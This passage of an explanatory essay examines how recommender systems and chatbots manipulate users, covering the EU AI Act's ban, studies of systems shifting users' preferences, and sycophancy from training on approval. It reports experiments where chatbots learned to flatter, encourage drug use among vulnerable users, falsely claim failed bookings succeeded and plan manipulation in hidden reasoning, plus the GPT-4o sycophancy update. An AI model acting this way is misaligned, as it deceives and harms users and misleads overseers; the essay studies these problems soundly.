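| Bypasses reason | Partly: you scroll on without deciding to | No: you can weigh the message | No | Mostly not: you can weigh the request |
| Hidden influence | Yes: you can't see why a post is there | No | No | Yes, if a hidden motive is enough |
| Faulty belief, desire or emotion | Yes, if the anger is out of proportion | Slightly: a missed lesson hardly deserves guilt | No: she does want you to stay | Yes, if you think it will miss you |
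| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes: she enjoys your company | Yes |
| Intent | Yes, if it would stop once anger no longer held you | Yes, on the company's part | Yes | Yes, if it would stop once the words no longer worked |
| Covertness | Yes | No | No | Yes, about why it writes them |
| Harm | Depends on the comparison | Unlikely | Unlikely | Depends on what the extra time costs you |

The friend and the chatbot both say "don't go yet", so the difference must lie in why they say it. The friend is truthfully telling you that she would like you to stay, and you can weigh that against catching the last train. The chatbot would say it whether or not you had any reason to stay. If the friend were earning commission on your drinks, though, she would look much more like the chatbot. And if the chatbot said it because you had not saved your document, it would be giving you a good reason to stay.

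The language app is the easiest case to defend, because you chose the reminders when you were planning your week and can presumably turn them off. But your consent to reminders does not cover a message at 11 p.m. saying you have let everyone down, even if the app later learns that this works best.

A feed that has learned that cookery videos hold your attention has the same incentive as the outrage feed, meets the same test for intent, and is just as obscure about its ranking. If those three conditions were enough to make a feed manipulative, nearly every personalised feed would be, including ones that people are glad to have. So the case against the outrage feed depends on harm, on whether the anger it produces is justified, or on its readers' own wishes. Milli's audit supports the last of these, since people said they preferred the political tweets in a chronological feed to the ones Twitter's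 algorithm chose. It doesn't show that their anger was unjustified, which would depend on what the tweets were about.

### The European Union's prohibition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

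1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or the effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but under the guidelines it need not be a human one. The guidelines, citing Carroll and colleagues, include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback. They exclude incidental behaviour if the company took suitable precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so in this respect the law is broader than the hidden-influence account.

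The fourth condition makes the ban much narrower. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and it also counts harm that builds up slowly. It says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and partly subjective.

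The law does not cover the friend because she is not an AI system. The language app would almost certainly be lawful, since it is open about what it does and unlikely to cause serious harm. The outrage feed would probably be lawful too, at least when shown to typical adults, because the trials found modest average effects on feelings and attitudes, and a regulator would have to link the ranking to a significant harm. A regulator would have a much stronger case against a feed that kept showing a depressed 14-year-old videos about self-harm.

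A single "don't go yet" that keeps an adult online for ten more minutes would not meet the fourth condition. But suppose a companion chatbot learns which pleas keep a particular lonely user talking, and over several months she comes to depend on it and stops sleeping properly. The guidelines include a similar example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban would cover a game that hooks children with personalised, unpredictable rewards if serious harm was likely. Loneliness is not on that list, so a lonely adult would have to rely on the first ban.

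Seeking engagement is not illegal in itself. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines list companion systems built to be more engaging among the examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as they avoid manipulative or deceptive practices. That leaves open whether a particular chatbot is manipulative, because its maker will say that it is merely enjoyable to talk to. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.

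The guidelines count personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users can set preferences and controls. It is unclear how much transparency this requires. X has published its ranking weights, but most users could not work out from them why a post appeared.

### What users notice in chatbots

Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that trick or pressure people, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, extend the idea to conversation. Their definition covers manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent", so it doesn't depend on what the developer meant. From earlier research and reports of real incidents, they derived eleven patterns in five groups:

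| Group | What the chatbot's replies do |
|---|---|
| Content and belief | Distort what users take to be true, relevant or credible |
| Engagement and behaviour | Draw users into longer, repeated or unintended interaction |
| Decision and outcome | Steer users towards particular choices |
| Privacy and data | Coax out sensitive personal information |
| Transparency and accountability | Obscure where an answer came from or how far to trust it |

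Thirty-four people then saw a scenario for each pattern, with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply. They readily objected to false claims of authority, sexualised role-play, signs of a commercial motive and prying questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for ordinary helpfulness, especially when concentrating on a task. They disagreed about who was responsible, naming the company, the model or the user.

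The sample is too small to show how often people in general miss each pattern. Seeing a neutral reply for comparison probably also made the manipulation easier to spot than in a real conversation.

A minority recognised a pattern and accepted or even preferred it, because they found it comforting, convenient or fun. If these people understand the flattery and welcome it, Carroll and colleagues would say the chatbot has persuaded rather than manipulated them. On Noggle's account, it may still be manipulating them if they come away thinking their novel is better than it is.

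## Systems that change users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy

A user who has come to enjoy flattery is easier to please than one who wants honest criticism. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the best way for a recommender system to win clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and asks whether anyone has evidence for it.

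His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system earns reward for clicks over time.
2. What it shows people changes them.
3. Some of the changed people click more reliably.
4. So a good enough learner will bring those changes about.

The system need not understand politics for this to work.

### A worked example

Suppose a user clicks on news with probability 0.5 and on outrage videos with probability 0.4. Each outrage video the system shows raises the probability for outrage videos by 0.05, up to 0.9. The probability for news stays at 0.5. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the system shows only one kind of item.

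| Items shown | Only news | Only outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 15.25 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and always shows news. One that looks 20 steps ahead shows outrage, because it loses a few clicks on the first two videos but makes them up by the fifth and gains on every video after that.

Even a system with little foresight would favour outrage. If it maximises a discounted sum of clicks and the user never leaves, outrage is the better strategy whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.67. At that value, a click ten steps away counts for less than a fiftieth of a click now. The result depends much more on how easily the user's tastes change. If each video raised the probability of a click by 0.001 instead of 0.05, the two strategies would tie only after 201 videos.

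A one-step system can also start showing outrage by accident. Recommenders often try unfamiliar items to learn how people respond. Three outrage videos shown for that reason would raise the user's probability of clicking on outrage to 0.55, and the system would then show nothing else. The user ends up in the same state, although this system never gave up clicks to change their preferences.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, prove a general version of Russell's argument. They consider a user whose preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, and the system looks far enough ahead, then every optimal strategy causes the change. The theorem applies to optimal strategies, which real systems may never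 find.

### How well the premises hold

Recommenders have traditionally been short-sighted, as X's published formula still is. But several companies have tested systems that look further ahead:

- **YouTube.** Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, quotes the Google researcher Minmin Chen on a new algorithm called Reinforce: "We can really lead the users towards a different state". Chen was contrasting this with recommending familiar content, so the remark doesn't show that Reinforce made anyone more predictable.
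- **A video streaming platform.** *RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test covering 40 million users. Reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% compared with a one-step system.
- **Spotify.** *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a test in which both versions of the recommender favoured "sticky" discoveries, meaning items that people keep listening to after they first find them.
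- **Kuaishou.** A system that values the long-term relationship between viewers and creators ran for a fifth of users of this Chinese app's short-video feed in late 2024. It raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025).
- **Pinterest.** *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes three- to four-week tests on 1.5% of home-feed traffic, which credited recommendations with the engagement that followed them.

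It is therefore no longer safe to assume that deployed systems optimise only one step ahead, though many may still do so. RecoMind's reward covers only a single session. A session can easily fit the five steps in the worked example, but it would have to last an hour and 40 minutes to fit 201 half-minute videos.

The second premise has some experimental support. The trial on X found that the algorithm changed some political views, and that its influence on whom people followed lasted after they stopped using it. Liu's experiments on a YouTube-like site found almost no change in opinion after one sitting. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, call the wider evidence mixed, partly because studies define these terms differently. Another difficulty, raised in the forum post, is that telling someone about a YouTube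 channel can make their clicks more predictable without changing what they want, since they may have liked that kind of thing all along.

Users can also resist by clicking less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. A user who starts at x₀ and clicks on everything, while the system keeps recommending content at u₀, ends up at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where η is the weight of their original opinion. With η at 0.25, a user who starts at −1 and sees only content at +1 ends up at +0.5. A user who gradually clicks less drifts back to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to people who influence one another in a network. Both models assume that people have an innate opinion to return to, which is doubtful if a feed has also changed whom they follow.

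Russell's third premise is about predictability, but a person who ignores every video is perfectly predictable and gives the system no clicks. The system benefits from users with a strong and reliable interest in some kind of content. Political extremists may well have such an interest, judging by the Facebook sharing data that Germano and colleagues cite, but so do people who love baking. If the argument is right, the system gains by creating enthusiasts of any kind, and extremism would follow only where politics is the easiest way to create them.

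The forum post doubts that current systems can learn to change users' preferences, because changing people is hard and a system can gain more by serving the tastes they already have. Any gain from changing them might be too small to distinguish from noise. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes incentives that are merely "present" from those that are "revealed" or "pursued". An incentive is revealed if the learning method would tend to find the rewarded behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued only if the system actually behaves that way. Russell's premises show at most that the incentive is present.

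### Selecting for influence by accident

Krueger and colleagues tested when such an incentive is revealed. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 on the current turn and raises it by 1 on the next, much as changing a user's preferences loses clicks today and gains more later. The researchers set the agents to maximise only the current turn's reward, so the agents should always have defected. Those trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

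The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the agents now cooperated, especially in large populations, although nobody had changed the reward. Agents that had cooperated on the previous turn scored better in these comparisons, so selection favoured agents that gave up immediate reward for more reward later.

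A company that keeps the winner of a long A/B test makes the same kind of selection, even if each version looks only one step ahead. Some agents failed even without such selection. Three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time, although the method was set to ignore the future. The agents' consecutive choices tended to match, so they were often cooperating when they received the reward for having cooperated before.

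Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that seeing an article at the top of the page always makes a user more interested in its topic, and that users visit more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. They scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training made it more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user was left. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally.

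The simulation shows that a training method can increase the drift without any change to the goal. It is not evidence that real readers would change, because the researchers built the drift into it. To counter the problem, they moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made earlier. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

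### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested something closer to Russell's political example. Their Q-learning system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned 1 point per click and weighted future clicks almost as heavily as present ones. It had data on how often the user had clicked on each source, but not on the user's preferences.

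There were five types of user. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other kind. The crucial assumption was that seeing articles from the other side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplied that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a factor averaging more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Right-wing users reacted in the same way to left-wing articles, and centrists did not change.

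To see why this creates an incentive, suppose each opposing article multiplies the chance by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong left user. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the first seven raise the chance from 40% to the maximum.

The system learned a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, though they were unlikely to click on them, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they already preferred. It followed the same three phases with partisan users whose starting preferences had not appeared in training.

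Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simpler strategy that recommended sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever had done best. They find it worrying that the system learned to polarise people when this strategy did nearly as well. But about a third of the strategy's random recommendations to a partisan came from the other side, so it benefited from polarisation too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a system could do without any polarisation.

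The assumption about people matters more. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it greatly simplifies the research they based it on, in which Christopher Bail and colleagues found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. If opposing articles have little effect on real readers' views, as was mostly the case with the videos shown to Liu's participants, the strategy would only lose clicks.

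### Estimating shifts and penalising them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a recommender, companies estimate how it would change users' preferences. The company trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers each user's preferences from those choices and learns how preferences tend to change. The company can then run a new recommender on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

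To judge the result, the company needs a "safe shift", a change in preferences that it trusts not to be especially harmful. The method measures how far a recommender departs from it with this formula:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ describes the user's preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ describes what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences, and E is an average over the possible outcomes. If a user now gives a video 8 points but would have given it 3 under the safe shift, that step adds 5 to the distance.

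The paper uses two safe shifts. One keeps the user's initial preferences, u₀. The other, called the "natural" shift, uses the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, uₜʳⁿᵈ. Subtracting both distances from engagement and rearranging gives a new reward for each step:

xₜ·uₜ + ν₁(xₜ·u₀) + ν₂(xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the user's other two selves count. In the experiments, all three had equal weight.

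The researchers represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle, with everyone starting near 130°. They assumed that users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while still caring about their current ones. They also made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, so that a system could gain engagement by moving users there. The table shows the total value of the chosen items to each version of the user.

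| Judged by | One-step system | Long-term system | Long-term system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the one-step system, but its users came to choose items they would originally have found worthless. The one-step system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to where they started.

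Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised system as having "slightly lower engagement", but its engagement was 30% lower than the unpenalised system's, and lower even than the one-step system's. Few companies would accept that voluntarily. Unsurprisingly, the penalised system did well on the two safe measures, since they were part of what it was trained to maximise.

The researchers then tried the method using the learned model in place of the true users, as a company would have to. The penalised system still scored much higher than the unpenalised one, so the model could rank the two correctly. But the model gave the unpenalised system a combined score of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true score was 3.36. A company relying on the model would have seen a problem but underestimated its size.

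All of this took place in an environment designed to reward manipulation, as the paper acknowledges. The method also needs a reasonable account of how preferences lead to choices, and real people's preferences depend on beliefs about much more than what the feed will show next.

### Looking for the effect in live systems

There appears to be no published study showing that a live recommender has learned to pursue changes in its users' preferences. The nearest evidence is *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026), a large field experiment on a short-video platform. The platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

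Luo thinks the campaign led the recommender to test some content more widely than it otherwise would have, and that the algorithm learned to keep showing it because people responded well. This resembles the accident in the worked example, except that Luo thinks the demand already existed. It is hard to tell from clicks alone whether a system has found an existing preference or created a new one.

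A company could test this more directly by randomly assigning users to a one-step or a long-term recommender, as in the RecoMind trial, and leaving them there for several months. It could then move both groups to the same feed and compare what they chose and what they said they wanted. A difference would show that the long-term system had changed people's preferences more than the one-step system had, or in a different direction.

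More evidence would be needed to show that the system had learned to change users' preferences on purpose, in the sense of pursuing the incentive to do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest retraining the system in a setting where its recommendations don't affect users' later preferences, which is the same kind of test as for the pleading chatbot, but this is possible only in simulation. In a live system, the best clue would be a series of recommendations that got fewer clicks at first and gained more later only because the user's preferences had changed.

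### Which changes are wrong

The arithmetic in the worked example would be the same if the outrage videos were replaced with opera. After ten recordings, a listener who used to click on opera 40% of the time would click on it 90% of the time, but many people would be grateful for the change. Schools and museums also change people's tastes, often deliberately. The mathematics cannot be used to identify which changes are wrong unless someone first decides what to compare them with.

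One answer is that a shift in preferences is wrong if it would not have happened without the recommender. But it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise. A random feed is a poor substitute for life without YouTube, because people would still have television and friends. In the 2022 simulation, the random feed also moved users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. Changes that would have happened anyway aren't always good either, since a person becoming an alcoholic needs something to interrupt that change.

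Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this approach more flexible by letting the baseline vary. They suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They would then limit how far a system may move someone's preferences from the baseline, both at any one time and in total over a period. They don't specify the limits, and it is hard to see how anyone would choose them, since a good teacher can change a pupil's tastes in a week.

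A system could instead serve the preferences people had when they started using it. This would protect the news reader from outrage, but it would also lock people into tastes they might have outgrown. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives the example of Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those habits.

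This baseline also leaves some incentives to change people. In another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system serving his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

A user's later approval of a changed preference is weak evidence that the change was good if the system produced that approval. People do often judge an experience best afterwards, and most opera lovers are glad that somebody introduced them to it. But in the same paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one loses the system 100 points but makes him a believer, and each one after that earns 100. A system that scores Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him if it plans three steps ahead. A system that scores only his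 final view will convert him even if it plans one step ahead. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls something similar "preference laundering" and warns that personalised chatbots could do it through long interaction.

Shortening the system's horizon would stop some slow forms of influence, but it would also favour clickbait, and YouTube adopted a longer horizon partly to avoid clickbait. The paper compares eight objectives, including the three above in some form, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective accepts a system only if every self the user might become would rate it at least as good as no system, which in Bob's case rules out every system except one that does nothing.

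These baselines mostly compare tastes and leave out what people want to become. Someone who signs up for an opera course may not enjoy opera yet, but she has asked for her taste to change, unlike the reader who opened an app for the news. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its model cannot express such wishes directly. Asking users about these wishes in advance would make many deliberate changes easier to justify, but requiring this as a general rule would be too strict, because people also come to love things they never meant to try.

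For those cases, later approval should count for something, provided it doesn't rest on a mistake. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. That would rule out converting Bob, whose approval depends on false beliefs, but not the outrage feed if every video were accurate. Suppose the feed's viewer learns how it built up his taste, spends a month away from it, and still wants to go back. Although his earlier self never asked for this change and it would not have happened without the feed, he now has as much reason to trust his own judgement as the opera lover does.

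## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Bob was converted by a conspiracy video and ended up approving of a system that had misled him. Chatbot companies face a more everyday version of this problem, because they train their products partly on users' approval, and people can approve of answers that are bad for them. Critics mostly complain about sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with, flatters or validates its user more than is warranted.

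### How approval becomes a training signal

A chatbot begins as a model that predicts text. Its developers train it to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then usually train it on people's judgements. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid judges compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. The developers adjust the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

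Users can also judge answers, by tapping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers side by side. Their ratings cost the company almost nothing, and users know better than a paid judge what they were asking for. ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization".

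Users' approval also influences chatbots less directly, through A/B tests. If a company releases whichever version of a chatbot brings the most people back, it favours whatever causes return visits, even without training the model on those visits. Selection had a similar effect in Krueger's experiments.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, openly optimised for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how a reward model was trained on signals collected automatically from users' conversations. The chatbot drafted several replies each time, and the system rejected those that scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The higher retention suggests that users liked the replies and weren't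 just taking longer to get what they came for, but neither result shows whether they were better off.

### Why a pleasing answer can beat a helpful one

People often rate an answer within seconds, but its consequences may take months to appear. A man who asks whether to leave his job and open a candle shop can tell whether the reply is encouraging long before he can tell whether it is right.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight preference for agreement grows in training. In the idealised model they use, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

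new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how hard the developers optimise. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time, and judges prefer the agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. Under the usual statistical model, odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a reward gap of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, raising β by 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

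| Optimisation (β) | Answers that agree with the mistaken belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Heavy optimisation produces a model that agrees almost every time, even though the judges preferred agreement in only 60% of comparisons. If they had preferred it in 45%, training at β = 5 would have reduced sycophancy, cutting the rate from 30% to 14%. The starting rate also matters. With the 60–40 split, a model that initially agreed with the mistake once in a thousand answers would still do so less than 1% of the time after training at β = 5.

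Picking the best of several drafts, as Chai did, has a similar effect. If agreeing replies always score higher, choosing the best of four drafts also raises their share from 30% to 76%. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. They also show that sycophancy may increase even when corrections score higher on average, since a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate when optimisation is strong.

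Some groups of judges favour agreeable answers more than others do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human judgements. Crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points; the remaining cases were ties. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset whose judges came from five countries.

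When the judges favoured agreement, the user was often right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment judges leaned against it by 2.3 points. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so this doesn't prove that ordinary users are worse judges than paid ones.

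### An experiment with simulated users

Training a chatbot on its users' approval can teach it worse habits than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to give more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

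| Task | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes being supported | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight or similar, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and rates later replies higher if it feels good | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
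| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question and likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training went on. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because at first the researchers had every simulated user reward these behaviours. A model trained to please people who want encouragement to take drugs will probably learn to give it.

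The researchers then made the therapy task more realistic by limiting vulnerable users to as little as 2% of the total, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to distinguish the two groups from hints about their character and gave harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable ones. If each user approved of only one kind of reply, sound advice for everyone would please 98% of users, but a chatbot that could tell the groups apart would please them all. Vulnerable users were easy to spot because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

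One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem solved. Even without the safety data, the tests often failed to detect the harm, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

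The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped, but not reliably. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, yet the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped giving false information about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to detect.

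When the researchers let one chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful replies as for the user's own good. Some of the reasoning explicitly planned to manipulate the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so these passages are not conclusive evidence of intent.

The experiment's relevance to real chatbots depends on whether some real users reward harmful replies and reveal this tendency in what they write. Both seem likely for at least a small minority, though Williams and colleagues concede that the advice task was unrealistic. They reproduced the main result on Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. They also tried rewarding approval over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots were not much more harmful than before. The study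 therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit users within one or two turns of conversation, but it provides little evidence about manipulation planned over weeks.

### Whether approval is to blame for sycophancy

Research on newer models complicates the idea that training on approval causes sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. Before preference training, each model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

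One of the largest later increases came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a stage that doesn't use human approval. After it, the model OLMo 3's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues put more of the responsibility on developers' choice of training data than on users' tastes.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) finds that the word "sycophancy" has been used for two different behaviours. When a question came with a suggested wrong answer, even models that had only been pretrained moved towards it, and they moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than from someone unreliable. But when the user objected to an answer they had already given, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", those models mostly kept it. Every model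 with further training gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. So models seem to pick up deference to a claim in pretraining and the tendency to cave in to an objection later.

Developers can also produce sycophancy by training for a pleasant manner. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users stated their own beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained a small model with rewards from an AI judge. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judge's rules stressed qualities such as supportiveness than when they played those qualities down.

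These studies weaken the claim that RLHF is the main source of sycophancy. But none of them isolated the effect of training a chatbot on ongoing ratings from its users, so they don't show that training on the approval of millions of users is harmless. OpenAI tried adding such ratings to its training in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

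In its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that ChatGPT's memory of users can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

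The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company chose the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

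The A/B test had measured users' approval, which the new training signal also rewarded. If users give flattering answers more thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter and will then do well in a test that counts them. Only a measure that didn't depend on immediate approval, such as the testers' judgement, could have revealed the problem. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction might expose bad advice once users discover it, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people dependent.

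### What staff told reporters

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the update and its aftermath. Much of what follows rests on unnamed staff. According to the article, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success by April 2025. Four employees said that the version later released, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

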